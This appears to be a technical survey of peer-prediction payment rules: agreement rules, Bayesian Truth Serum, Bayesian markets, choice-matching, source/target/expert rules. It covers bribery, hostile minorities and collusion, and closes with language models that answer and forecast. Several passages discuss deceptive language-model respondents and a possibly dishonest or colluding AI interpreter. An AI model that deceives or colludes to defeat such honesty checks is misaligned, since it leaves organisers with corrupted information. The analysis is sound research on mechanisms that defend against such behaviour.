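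The determinant rule has the same resting point as the two-question rule if buyers apply one line to every blender. But when impressions are richer than "yes" or "no", a buyer has a reason to choose her answers together. The rule pays nothing for a pair of blenders if she says "yes" to both. If she loved one and only liked the other, she can expect to gain by saying "no" to the second, because her peer is more likely to dislike that one. If she liked both equally, changing one answer to "no" wouldn't help, because she couldn't tell which one her peer was more likely to dislike. Frongillo and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule even against such strategies when impressions are only "yes" or "no", but not when they are richer.

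These theoretical results assume that people notice small differences in expected pay and gradually respond to them. Where that happens, Frongillo and colleagues suggest that the organiser change how the answers are combined. For example, a teacher could pass an assignment if any of its graders approved it. If each grader approved half the assignments, and the bell curves were those of the blender example, two-thirds of the assignments would pass with two graders and three-quarters with three.

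## Respondents with outside motives, since 2015

The proofs behind these payment rules exclude a buyer who also cares how her review affects sales, perhaps because her cousin makes the blender. Her *outside stake* is what she gains from a false answer's effect on the world, apart from the shop's payment. She tells the truth only if lying would reduce her expected payment by at least that much.

### What a lie costs

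Under the two-question agreement rule, if the other buyers are honest, a false "yes" loses a dissatisfied buyer 0.267 points, and a false "no" loses a satisfied buyer 0.114. If a point is worth k dollars and the stake is S dollars, honesty requires

0.267k ≥ S from a dissatisfied buyer, and
0.114k ≥ S from a satisfied one.

Suppose the cousin's gratitude is worth $20 to the buyer. At $50 a point, a false "yes" costs her only $13.33, so she lies, and the shop has to pay $75 a point to stop her. The shop has to pay $175 a point to stop a satisfied buyer who works for a rival and would gain $20 from a false "no". She can infer less about her peer's experience from her own, so she loses less by lying.

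The shop seldom knows who has such a stake, so it must offer the higher rate to everyone. Honest buyers then earn an average of $14 a review, although most would have told the truth without the higher rate. If one buyer in a hundred has a stake, the shop spends $1,400 for each lie it prevents. Honest buyers also lose $175 on about 20% of their reviews.

The shop can also reduce each reviewer's stake by publishing only the share of "yes" answers. One review among a hundred moves that share by one percentage point, and one among a thousand moves it by a tenth of a point. The stake shrinks in proportion, so with ten times as many reviewers the shop can pay a tenth as much per point. It then gets ten times as many honest reviews for the same $1,400 total.

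Lying also lowers a respondent's expected score under the Bayesian Truth Serum, but anyone willing to accept the loss can push the results towards the answer she wants. In the blender example, a false "yes" loses a dissatisfied buyer 0.39 points of expected information score, and a false "no" loses a satisfied buyer 0.49. An answer that turns out far rarer than people predicted can lose a respondent many more points. But these penalties deter nobody unless the organiser collects them. Where the top scorers win a bonus and the others pay nothing, as in Weaver and Prelec's experiments, a liar can lose only her chance of the bonus.

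### Small lies and private facts

A yes/no answer is either true or false, so a large enough payment can rule out the lie. With probabilities, a respondent can lie by a little. Suppose an expert's real probability is q, and by stating r instead she loses k(r − q)² dollars under a quadratic scoring rule but gains s(r − q) dollars from the effect on some decision. Her net gain is largest at

r = q + s / (2k).

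If s is $100 and k is $1,000, she exaggerates by 5 percentage points. Doubling the payment halves the exaggeration but never removes it, because a very small lie costs her almost nothing.

In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider a city that asks experts how likely a flood is before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some experts have ties to construction firms, and others own property that the barriers would devalue. The paper proves that for any decision that responds to the forecasts, and any finite budget for paying the experts, some beliefs and stakes will distort the decision. The unavoidable distortion is proportional to the experts' total stakes divided by the budget. If the city's spending is proportional to the average forecast, the distortion also falls as the number of experts rises.

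The city has an advantage over the blender shop because it can wait and see whether the flood comes. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer-prediction model that deals with competing motives of this kind, but there is one for a related motive, privacy. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2018) considers a researcher who wants to know how many university professors have AIDS. A professor who has it may fear the consequences if others find out, so she may refuse to take part or lie.

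Ordinary peer prediction adds to a respondent's privacy risk, because her answer determines her peer's payment and the peer can learn something about her answer from that payment. Ghosh and colleagues base the payments on totals with random noise added. The noise provides *differential privacy*, a guarantee that one person's answer can change the probability of any result only slightly, which limits how much she can lose by telling the truth. More noise makes the estimate less accurate but may persuade more people to take part. With further assumptions about how people value privacy, the total cost of the survey falls towards zero as the number of respondents grows. But if there is no limit to how highly people may value their privacy, no finite payment will persuade everyone to take part and answer honestly, so the method has to work even when some don't.

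Caring about the result can also encourage honesty. In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) study voters with partial information about which of two options is better. Their method collects the voters' signals and selects the option that a majority would favour. Honesty is an equilibrium, and no coalition of voters can get an outcome it prefers by lying. By contrast, a buyer with a cousin in the business wants the result to be "yes" even if the blender is bad.

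### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

A briber can give an outside stake to people who had none. This became a practical concern for the developers of Ethereum, a platform for running programs on a shared public ledger. In a history of its Casper project, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) traces the idea to a Skype call in the summer of 2014. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, asked a security question, and a developer answered, "I can just bribe them to do it". In the history's example, a bribe changes the equilibrium of a two-player game, and the briber has to pay 6 units to get the outcome he wants.

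A few months later, Buterin (2015) described a bribe that can cost the briber nothing in *The P + epsilon Attack*. He credits it to Andrew Miller, not the Miller of the peer-prediction method. The target was SchellingCoin, a proposed scheme in which users vote on whether a statement is true. Those who vote with the majority receive a reward P, and the rest receive nothing. As under output agreement, people vote honestly because they expect others to.

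The attacker promises to pay everyone who votes falsely P + ε, slightly more than the reward, but only if the majority votes honestly.

| What most others do | Honest vote earns | False vote earns, no bribe | False vote earns, with bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Vote falsely | 0 | P | P |

The bribe makes voting falsely the better choice for a voter, whatever she expects the others to do. If everyone votes falsely, the false answer wins, the scheme itself pays the voters, and the attacker pays nothing. Voters can doubt that the attack will succeed, as long as they believe the attacker would compensate them if it failed. He can assure them of this with a contract that executes automatically or with money held by a trusted third party.

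A commenter under DanielVarga (2015), *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the false vote is dominant, because the game would then have only one equilibrium. The doubt is partly justified. Suppose 51 of 101 voters are honest and 50 are not. An honest voter who switches sides also changes the majority, so she earns P either way, and a false voter who switches loses ε. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this split is an equilibrium in which the truth wins and the attacker owes 50 bribes. But if a single honest voter votes false by mistake, the false side wins and the 50 remaining honest voters get nothing, so a large crowd is unlikely to maintain this exact split.

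Comparing answers across questions doesn't prevent the attack. Suppose a manufacturer wants praise for one blender, and its buyers also review many others, which they judge honestly. Under the two-question rule, a dissatisfied buyer expects these points for her answer about that blender:

| What its other buyers do | "No" earns | "Yes" earns, no bribe | "Yes" earns, with bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
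| Answer honestly | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0.133 + ε |
| All say "yes" | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rule subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which it calculates from answers about blenders in general, 70% of which are "yes". Unanimous praise for one blender therefore earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, compared with an honest average of 0.08. At $50 a point, the manufacturer has to promise just over $13.33 for each false "yes", payable only if the others are honest. If a dissatisfied buyer thinks at least 31% of the others will say "yes" regardless, she expects to earn more by joining them, even without a bribe. The theorems behind the rule don't cover this case because they assume respondents treat all questions alike.

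The free bribe works only because the scheme rewards liars for agreeing with one another. If the shop uses flat pay and spot checks, a buyer's pay doesn't depend on other buyers, so the briber has to compensate every liar for her expected loss even when the attack succeeds. The same is true of the flood experts, because the city pays them according to what happens. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough budget can then make a rational construction firm give up bribery. In their model, the firm promises an expert a share of everything the city spends, including what it would have spent anyway. The more the city pays for accuracy, the less the promise shifts her forecast, until the extra spending it produces is worth less to the firm than the bribe costs.

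### Defences against the free bribe

Buterin considers three defences for schemes with no outside check. One is to let the next round of voting decide who deserved the rewards in this round. An attacker then has to control every later round too, which in principle requires unlimited money. But if he pays the full bribe in one distant round, voters in the round before it expect the attack to succeed and go along with it, and so on back to the present. Corrupting thousands of rounds therefore costs little more than corrupting one. People also care less about distant rewards, so the sum he needs is large but finite.

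Paul Sztorc proposed a simpler defence. Each voter puts down a deposit, and voters in the minority lose more of it the closer the vote is, up to the whole deposit when the vote is almost evenly split. Suppose 101 voters each put down $20 and the reward is a dollar. To protect a false voter against the worst case, the attacker has to promise more than $21, and with 50 false voters he would owe over $1,050 if he narrowly failed. Without deposits, he would owe little more than $50. The deposits don't remove the incentive to vote falsely, and an attacker who succeeds still pays nothing. They protect the scheme only if no attacker can convince voters that he has enough money to keep his promise.

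Buterin finds that the last idea, exploiting the attacker, also fails. If each voter votes honestly with probability 0.6 and falsely with probability 0.4, the truth will probably win, and the group collects both the rewards and the bribes. But a single voter in a large crowd hardly affects the result, so her expected earnings rise linearly with her probability of voting falsely, and she earns the most by always voting falsely.

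The same argument applies to Bitcoin. Its miners use computing power to extend a shared ledger, and in 2015 they earned 25 bitcoins for each block they added, provided the other miners accepted the version containing it. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins for each block added to his own version, payable only if that version lost. Bitcoin had survived despite this weakness, and Buterin suggests that miners may be altruistic enough to leave attackers unsure of success. He adds that voting schemes may work in practice for the same reason.

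Miners also have an outside stake in honesty, because an attack may reduce the value of what they own. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) argues that this stake offers less protection than an earlier estimate suggested. In that estimate, a bribe had to cover a miner's expected loss from a successful attack. But a small miner's decision barely changes the chance of success, and most of the damage falls on others, so she may accept much less. Similarly, a blender buyer who values honest reviews may sell her own answer cheaply, since one false review does little harm to the reviews she relies on.

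### A hostile minority

Some respondents may lie without being bribed because they want to ruin a competitor or discredit the survey, and they don't mind losing money. In later work, the hostile respondents may be deceptive language models. The payments can't make such respondents honest, but they may still give everyone else a reason to be honest.

Suppose a share g of the buyers swap "yes" and "no" on every blender. Under the two-question rule, an honest buyer averages 0.08 points with an honest peer and −0.08 with a swapping one. Her overall average is

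(1 − g) × 0.08 + g × (−0.08) = 0.08(1 − 2g).

This is zero when half the buyers swap. When more than half swap, it is negative and swapping becomes the better choice. If a share r answer at random instead, she averages zero with each of them, so her overall average is 0.08(1 − r), which stays positive as long as anyone else is honest.

| Share of hostile buyers | Honest pay if they swap | Honest pay if they answer at random |
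|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| 30% | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.040 |
| 70% | −0.032 | 0.024 |

The amount a buyer loses by lying shrinks by the same factor as honest pay. If 30% of buyers swap, the shop has to pay 2.5 times as much per point to outweigh a given outside stake. Once most buyers swap, raising the payments doesn't help, although surrogate scoring rules can still work if the organiser knows a suitable fact about the world.

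A hostile group can do more damage by pooling its members' experiences, since enough of them together can tell whether the design is really good. If they then say "no" to every good blender and "yes" to every bad one, an honest buyer averages −0.2 points with a hostile peer, so her overall average is

0.08(1 − g) − 0.2g,

which is negative once g exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. At exactly that share, good and bad blenders both get 64% "yes" answers, so the reviews stop telling the shop anything at the point where honesty stops paying.

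Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, derive a general condition of this kind for correlated agreement. They study companies that train a model by combining smaller models trained on users' own devices, and they want to pay users for submitting their real models. Let α be the probability that an honest peer says "bad" when the truth is "good", and β the probability that she says "good" when the truth is "bad". Let α* and β* be the same error rates for the most accurate judge possible. Honesty survives a hostile share g if

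(1 − g) / g > (1 − α* − β*) / (1 − α − β).

If honest peers are as accurate as the best judge, the right-hand side is 1 and the limit is one half. Blender buyers have α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, so against a group that always knows the truth, the right-hand side is 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the limit is again 2/7.

The proof assumes that reversing the most accurate judge's answers does the most harm possible. This is true when "good" and "bad" are equally likely. But if 90% of designs are good, the most accurate guess from one buyer's experience is always "good", so α* = 0 and β* = 1. The right-hand side is then zero, and the condition holds for any hostile share below 100%. Yet honest buyers still lose money when most buyers reverse their answers. The condition is valid if α* and β* are instead the error rates of the judge whose error rates have the smallest *sum*.

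Liu and Wei also ran a test with two image classifiers, each serving as the other's peer. To simulate a 30% hostile share, they averaged the peer's predictions, giving weight 0.7 to those for the original images and 0.3 to those for deliberately distorted versions. As a classifier misreported more of its labels, its score fell steadily on handwritten digits and less steadily on small photographs. The simulated attack is mild because the averaging can't change a label that the peer gives more than 71% probability on the original image, whereas a hostile respondent could change any label.

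*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) sets a stronger requirement. The rule must stay informed truthful, to within a small error, even when adversaries can share all their signals and report anything. The comparison is deliberately harsh, because it sets the lowest pay the adversaries can cause for honesty against the highest pay they can cause for lying.

Their simplest rule pays each respondent for the information her answers carry about a random peer's answers, using the measure by which honest blender buyers earn 0.08. With many questions and respondents, the proof allows for an error of about 4g, where g is the share of hostile respondents. In the blender example, honesty is therefore guaranteed to pay more than uninformative answers only if the hostile share is below 2%, which keeps the error below 0.08.

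A second rule reduces the error by treating a respondent's comparisons with each peer as a separate batch. A hostile peer can falsify only her own batch, so a suitable learning algorithm can recover the pattern that most batches share. The error then shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. But the algorithm's proof holds only when at most 1/900 of the respondents are hostile, so it does not cover a group of fewer than 900 people with even one adversary. The rule also assumes that every pair of respondents is related in the same way, and it compares honesty only with cases where all the non-hostile respondents use the same strategy.

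The figure of 1/900 probably reflects the method of proof more than the point at which the rule actually fails, and Schoenebeck and colleagues note that any better learning algorithm would directly improve the rule. Much of the gap between 1/900 and one half comes from differences in the guarantees. Liu and Wei require only that honesty be a respondent's best choice when the other non-hostile respondents are honest, and do not address whether non-hostile respondents could earn more by lying together.

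Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing adversaries to future work. Their rules pay for the information in a review, so a hostile buyer who reverses every review can still earn as much as an honest one.

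## Turning the answer into a forecast, 2012 to 2026

A respondent who gives an answer and a prediction separately can predict honestly and answer at random. Several payment rules published since 2012 prevent this by using the answer to make a forecast or a bet, so that a false answer leads to a worse forecast or bet. The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues already worked this way, but the shop had to know the prior. The newer rules get the missing information from other respondents.

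### Shifting another buyer's forecast

The Bayesian Truth Serum can fail in small groups. With only three buyers, each comparison is between one other buyer's answer and that buyer's own prediction. Prelec's formula for small groups adds an imaginary "yes" and "no" so that no share is zero. If the other buyer says "yes", the share of "yes" counts as two-thirds, although she predicted 75.7%. If she says "no", it counts as one-third, although she predicted 56.7%. Either way, "yes" looks less common than predicted. A satisfied buyer therefore lies, because she expects an information score of 0.34 per comparison from "no" and −0.23 from "yes".

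Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, a corrected version of a 2012 paper, solve this for yes/no questions and any group of at least three. Alice still gives an answer and a prediction, but the organiser scores her answer differently:

1. It takes the prediction y of another buyer, Bob, that a buyer will say "yes".
2. It moves y up to y + δ if Alice answered "yes", or down to y − δ if she answered "no". The shift δ is the smaller of y and 1 − y, so the result always stays between 0 and 1.
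3. It scores the shifted forecast z against the answer of a third buyer, Chloe. The score is 2z − z² if Chloe says "yes" and 1 − z² if she says "no".

The organiser scores Alice's own prediction against Chloe's answer by the same formula and adds the two scores together.

This is a quadratic scoring rule. If the real probability is p, stating z instead of p lowers the expected score by (p − z)². Alice therefore wants the shifted forecast to be as close as possible to p, the probability she would give to a "yes" from Chloe if she knew both her own signal and Bob's.

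| Bob's signal | Bob's prediction | After Alice's "yes" | After Alice's "no" | p if Alice is satisfied | p if Alice is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.757 | 1 | 0.514 | 0.806 | 0.606 |
| "No" | 0.567 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.606 | 0.515 |

Bob's prediction always lies between the two values of p, because Alice's experience would raise it if she was satisfied and lower it if she was not. An honest answer therefore moves the forecast toward p. The forecast may overshoot, as it does here, but it still ends up closer to p than it would after a lie.

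A satisfied buyer expects 0.757 points from "yes" and 0.705 from "no". A dissatisfied buyer expects 0.688 from "no" and 0.567 from "yes". If Alice flips a coin instead of reporting truthfully, she expects 0.037 fewer points on average. In general, a lie lowers the expected score by 4δ times the distance between p and Bob's prediction, so a larger shift gives a stronger incentive to tell the truth. In an earlier technical report, Witkowski and Parkes used half the shift, which halves the loss from lying.

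If everyone flips a coin and predicts an even split, nobody gains by changing alone. Each earns 1.25 points in total, compared with 1.53 for honest buyers. But if everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone else will, each earns the maximum of 2 points. Witkowski and Parkes accept that other equilibria are unavoidable without some trusted reports. For groups of four or more, they suggest leaving out one person at random and giving her whatever the others don't earn from a fixed budget. The group then receives the same total whatever its members report, so on average they gain nothing by acting together, whether they lie or tell the truth.

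### A bet on the other answers

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the prediction with a decision to trade. The organiser creates an asset that will pay one dollar multiplied by the share of "yes" answers, so it will pay 90 cents if 90% of the answers are "yes". Everyone answers the question, and the organiser then draws a random price between zero and one dollar. People who answered "yes" may buy the asset from the organiser at that price, and people who answered "no" may sell it to the organiser. The organiser trades with one group only if most of the other group also wants to trade.

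In a large, honest crowd, satisfied buyers expect the asset to be worth 75.7 cents and dissatisfied buyers expect 56.7 cents. Both groups want to trade only if the price falls between these values. A satisfied buyer's average profit is

(0.757 − 0.567)² / 2 = 0.018,

or 1.8 cents, and a dissatisfied buyer expects the same from selling. If a satisfied buyer answers "no", she can only sell, and at every price where trade takes place she expects to sell for less than the asset is worth. She declines and earns nothing. A coin flip therefore loses half her expected profit, or 0.9 cents.

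Without the condition on the other group, a dissatisfied buyer would do better by lying. If the organiser traded at any price, that buyer would expect to earn 16 cents by answering "yes" and buying whenever the price was low, but only 9 cents by answering "no" and selling whenever it was high.

If everyone flips a coin, everyone expects the asset to be worth 50 cents. No price then attracts both buyers and sellers, so nobody trades or earns anything. If everyone says "yes", there are no sellers, so again nobody earns anything. Both ways of ignoring the signal therefore pay less than honesty, an improvement on the robust serum. Swapping "yes" and "no" still pays as much as honesty, but Baillon thinks the true answer is the obvious one to coordinate on.

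The organiser has to subsidise the market, since both sides expect a profit. For groups as small as four, the organiser can base each person's asset on the answers of three others, chosen at random, and cancel that person's trade if all three agree. The method handles only yes/no questions, and it requires that people who would honestly say "yes" expect more "yes" answers than people who would honestly say "no" do. Baillon advises against using it for shameful behaviour, where people tend to misjudge how often others break the rules, and warns that a small profit may not be enough to get people to admit something sensitive.

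### Sharing a score with people who gave the same answer

Choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, introduced, allows more than two answers. Each respondent answers the question and predicts the share of other people who will choose each option. Her payment is

λS + (1 − λ)S̄,

where S is the score of her own prediction under a proper scoring rule, S̄ is the average prediction score of the *other* people who gave the same answer, and λ is a weight between zero and one. If nobody else chose one of the options, she receives zero.

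If a satisfied buyer answers "no", part of her payment depends on the predictions of dissatisfied buyers, which she thinks are too low. With a large honest crowd and the logarithmic rule, a buyer's expected S̄ for each answer equals her expected score under the peer-prediction method, so lying lowers it. But here the forecast attached to each answer comes from the people who gave it, so the shop doesn't need the prior. Answering by coin flip lowers a buyer's expected payment by about 0.04(1 − λ), or 0.02 if the two parts have equal weight.

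Cvitanić and colleagues point out that most people in a large survey need only answer the question, as long as enough others also make predictions. The proof assumes that people with the same signal make the same prediction, but it still holds if their predictions are closer to each other than to those of people with other signals.

Participants get zero when an option is missing from their answers, a rule meant to discourage unanimity. The paper's two example scoring formulas never produce a positive score, so the organiser has to add a constant to keep zero from being a reward. With one point added, honest blender buyers average 0.41, and a group that always says "yes" gets zero.

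Random answers can still score higher than honest ones. If everyone flips a fair coin and predicts an even split, the average score is 0.31 after adding the point, which is less than the honest average. But if everyone says "yes" with probability 0.99, whatever their signal, and predicts 99%, both answers will appear in a large crowd and everyone will score about 0.94. Nobody gains by changing alone, because those who said "yes" and those who said "no" made the same prediction. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that if people with the same signal behave alike, every *strict* equilibrium is honest or a relabelling of honesty. The theorem doesn't exclude this equilibrium because it isn't strict.

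### Source, target and expert

*Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) gives a stronger guarantee with only three people. Two of them answer the question, and the organiser then randomly makes one the *source* and the other the *target*. The third person, the *expert*, forecasts the target's answer twice, once before and once after seeing the source's answer.

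Let t be the target's actual answer, Q(t) the probability that the expert gave it at first, and Q⁺(t) the probability she gave it after seeing the source's answer. The two rules pay as follows:

| Role | Source rule | Target rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | ln Q(t) + ln Q⁺(t) | ln Q(t) + ln Q⁺(t) |
| Source | ln Q⁺(t) − 3 ln Q(t) | −2 ln Q(t) |
| Target | 0 | ln Q⁺(t) − ln Q(t) |
| Total | 2 ln Q⁺(t) − 2 ln Q(t) | 2 ln Q⁺(t) − 2 ln Q(t) |

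The expert is paid the sum of two logarithmic scores, so she should report both of her forecasts honestly. Under the source rule, the source's answer affects only the revised forecast. If the others are honest, a true answer makes that forecast as accurate as possible. The target earns nothing, but she still had a reason to answer truthfully because she answered before the draw, when she might have become the source.

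The target rule pays the target if the revised forecast makes her answer look more likely than the first forecast did. This might seem to reward her for saying whatever the expert expects. To see why it doesn't, let a, b and c be the signals of the expert, target and source. By Bayes' rule,

P(b | a, c) / P(b | a) = P(c | a, b) / P(c | a).

The target's payment is the logarithm of the left-hand side. The right-hand side shows that she is in effect forecasting the *source's* answer, and that her own answer determines the forecast. The denominator doesn't depend on what she says, so she maximises her payment by telling the truth. Schoenebeck and Yu note that Prelec found a special case of this result in an unpublished 2001 paper.

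The argument depends on using the logarithmic scoring rule. In a counterexample with three possible answers and the quadratic rule, the target scores an average of 0.0878 if she is honest and 0.0990 if she says "2" whenever her honest answer is "1". The source rule keeps its truthful equilibrium with any strictly proper scoring rule, but the logarithmic rule also ensures that no other equilibrium has a higher total payoff.

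That total has a simple interpretation. If everyone is honest, its expected value is

2E[ln P(b | a, c) − ln P(b | a)] = 2I(B; C | A).

Here I(B; C | A) is the *conditional mutual information*, the information that the source's and target's signals share beyond what the expert already knows. In the blender example, seeing the source's answer raises the expert's expected score by 0.0143, from −0.593 to −0.579, so the three people earn 0.0286 in total. Garbling an answer can't create information, so no other equilibrium gives a higher total.

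If only the source answers by flipping a coin, she loses 0.036 on average under the source rule, and if only the target does, the target loses the same under the target rule. The expert mistakes the random answer for an honest one and her forecast gets worse, so the loss is more than twice what honest information is worth. If both flip coins and the expert knows it, her two forecasts are the same and the total is zero.

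But the total can hide large transfers. Under the source rule, an honest expert loses 1.17 points on average and an honest source gains 1.20. If both answers are random, the expert loses 1.39 and the source gains 1.39. The two people who answer therefore gain more together by answering at random than by being honest, and the expert loses more.

This is why Schoenebeck and Yu's definition of "strongly truthful" requires honesty to be a strict equilibrium and the group's total expected payment to be strictly higher than in any other equilibrium except a relabelling. If the blender buyers all take turns in all three roles, each averages 0.0095 by being honest and nothing by flipping coins. When everyone's signals are related in the same way, honesty then gives each person the highest payment of any equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike.

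The guarantee covers only equilibria, and people who share their earnings can earn far more. Suppose the source and target always say "yes". The expert knows this, but first gives "yes" a probability of 0.001 and then raises it to 1. Under the source rule, she loses 6.9 points and the source gains 20.7, for a total of 13.8. This isn't an equilibrium, because the expert would do better by forecasting honestly, but the source gains enough to compensate her.

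Both rules work for a single question, even if the three people's signals are of different kinds. In a version with only one round of reports, the expert revises the forecast using a randomly chosen hypothetical answer from the source, and the revised forecast is scored only if the source actually gave that answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum also fits the target rule. One respondent's prediction is the first forecast, the actual share of each answer in a very large crowd is the revised one, and the difference between their logarithmic scores is the information score. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest that a learning algorithm could replace the expert, so that people would only have to answer the question.

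### Carol the interpreter

Qiu and colleagues use the same idea in their second attempt to deal with dishonest respondents. Alice (the source) now reports only her answer. An interpreter, Carol (the expert), turns it into a forecast of the answer from Bob (the target), and the organiser pays Alice according to how much her answer helped the forecast. They then exchange roles so that Bob also has a reason to be honest.

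Suppose Carol knows the prior but has not used a blender, and Alice's payment is the improvement in Carol's logarithmic score. If Alice is honest, she earns 0.0175 on average, which is the mutual information between her signal and Bob's. If she answers by flipping a coin, she loses about 0.04, whereas she earned 0.2 for doing so under Qiu's first attempt. If everyone answers at random and Carol knows it, Alice earns nothing.

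A simplified formula in the slides adds up the probabilities that interpreters give to each person's actual answer after reading someone else's. Used as written, it would make a dissatisfied buyer lie, since she would expect 0.51 from "no" and 0.53 from "yes". The organiser has to use the logarithms of those probabilities instead, and also subtract the score of Carol's first forecast, because otherwise a group that always says "yes" would earn more than an honest one.

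Qiu and colleagues identify three weaknesses. Carol has to be honest and good at forecasting, Alice may know something that nobody else knows, and the participants may collude.

### Can Carol be trusted?

Carol needs the same prior as Alice and Bob and must reason correctly from it. The organiser might take Carol's role, but Qiu and colleagues have in mind AI respondents that know more than people do, and a human would not understand them well enough. Another powerful AI might understand them but be dishonest. Qiu and colleagues suggest paying Carol for accurate predictions.

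This gives Carol a reason to forecast honestly if she cares only about the payment. If she also has an outside stake, she can still distort her forecasts slightly, as the flood experts could.

The payment also gives her a reason to learn how one person's answers relate to another's, which she can do over many similar questions. Until she does, her mistakes can give Alice a reason to lie, just as a shop with the wrong prior gives its buyers one.

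The circle puzzle shows how much Carol may need to know. Alice knows the answer is 4 and expects Bob to say 3. If Carol can't solve the puzzle and expects people to agree, an answer of 3 helps her predict Bob and an answer of 4 misleads her, so Alice does better to say 3. Letting Alice explain herself would help, because she could write that the answer is 4 but most people say 3. But she could help Carol predict Bob just as well by writing only that most people say 3, and then the organiser would never learn the correct answer.

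### What only Alice knows

In this example, Alice has no reason to reveal the correct answer because Carol would learn nothing more about Bob from it. The same problem arises whenever Alice's information is unrelated to anything the others know.

Suppose Alice is an engineer who opens the blender's motor and finds out whether a bearing will fail within five years. Before she looks, either result is equally likely. Nobody else opens the motor, and the bearing has no effect on whether buyers are satisfied today. The shop would very much like to know what she found. But if Alice is satisfied, Carol's forecast that Bob will say "yes" is 0.757 whether Alice reports a sound bearing or a faulty one. Her extra payment for reporting on the bearing is

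ln(0.757 / 0.757) = 0.

She also earns nothing extra by lying about it, so the payment gives her no reason to tell the truth or to open the motor. Schoenebeck and Yu's theorem excludes such cases by requiring that any two different signals sometimes lead to different forecasts of another person's signal, given what the expert knows.

Qiu and colleagues propose a large and diverse group, so that Alice can never be sure that she is the only one who knows something. Suppose the organiser also asks Bob about the bearing, and there is a probability r that he has opened the motor too. If he has, Alice's report raises the probability that Carol gives to his finding from one half to one. If he hasn't, he says that he doesn't know, and her report makes no difference. Her expected reward for the truth is therefore

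r ln 2 ≈ 0.69r.

If r is 1%, she earns 0.0069 points, or about 35 cents at $50 a point. If r is 0.1%, she earns about 3.5 cents. Either amount is still a reason to tell the truth, but it may not justify the effort of opening the motor, and it would not outweigh a manufacturer's offer of $20 to keep quiet.

The group's diversity matters more than its size here. Adding a thousand ordinary buyers doesn't help, because none of them has looked inside the motor. Adding up Alice's scores against everyone in the group would increase her reward if a few of them had looked, but would also increase what the organiser pays for ordinary opinions. And some people, such as the sole witness to an accident, know that no one else has their information.

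### When Alice, Bob and Carol collude

A large and diverse group is also the proposed remedy for collusion. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) includes an example in which 40 of 100 respondents deviate together and the other 60 stay honest. Suppose a coalition of the same size, 40 of 100 blender buyers, agrees to say "yes" whatever happens, and Carol doesn't know about it. When the organiser compares coalition members with randomly chosen peers, each coalition member earns an average of 0.026 points for the improvement in Carol's forecast, compared with 0.0175 if everyone is honest.

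The coalition profits if it has at least 31 members. In a group of 1,000, it would need about 300. That many strangers would find it hard to agree on a plan, but one person could carry it out using 300 accounts.

Paying Carol for accuracy helps here. If she learns that 40% of people say "yes" regardless, she gives less weight to each "yes", and the coalition's average payment falls to slightly below zero. A member would then do better by leaving and reporting honestly, so the coalition has to keep Carol from finding out or recruit her.

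Recruiting Carol can be very profitable. Suppose the organiser pays Carol for both forecasts, as in the source rule, and pays Alice for the improvement. Their combined payment is twice the score of Carol's revised forecast. It averages −1.19 if everyone is honest and is zero if Alice and Bob always say "yes" and Carol predicts that they will. The gain is 68 times what Alice earns by being honest. It comes entirely from Carol's payment for accuracy, which is highest when the answers are easy to predict.

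Qiu and colleagues compare their remedy to Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability of a computer network to reach agreement even when some participants behave arbitrarily. But such networks tolerate only a limited share of bad participants. They also need to agree only on a common record, which doesn't have to match anything outside the network, while peer prediction is supposed to find out facts such as whether the blender works. In the talk, Qiu called the remedies for private information and collusion "more like heuristics than robust solutions" and asked the audience for better proposals.

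## Language models as respondents, 2024 to 2026

When answers are open-ended, Carol has to state how likely Bob is to write a particular paragraph. No human forecaster can do this, but a language model can, because it generates text one short piece at a time and gives each piece a probability. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu and colleagues, 2024), which used language models for peer prediction in a peer-review setting. In Qiu and colleagues' own experiments, models both write the answers and forecast them.

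### Scoring one model's answer with another

Each participating model answers the same question, and each takes turns as the source and the target. A separate model is the expert. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

1. The expert reads three earlier questions with the answers that the source and the target gave, presented as the work of two students, Alice and Bob.
2. It reads the new question and the source's answer.
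3. The program calculates the probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer, word for word.
4. The program repeats the calculation without showing the expert anything that the source wrote.

The source's score is

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

added up over all targets and experts. Schoenebeck and Yu's source rule subtracts the second term three times. Qiu and colleagues subtract it once, which makes the scores steadier but gives up the guarantee that honesty maximises the group's total payment.

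The published pseudocode also lets a model be its own target, although the proofs exclude this. An answer predicts itself perfectly, so a model would get more points from itself by being hard to predict. In the blender example, a buyer who flips a coin would gain 0.17 points from her own answer and lose 0.04 for each honest peer, so with three honest peers she would still score higher than by telling the truth.

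### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honest answers and honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. An honest source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and garbling the answer can't increase it.

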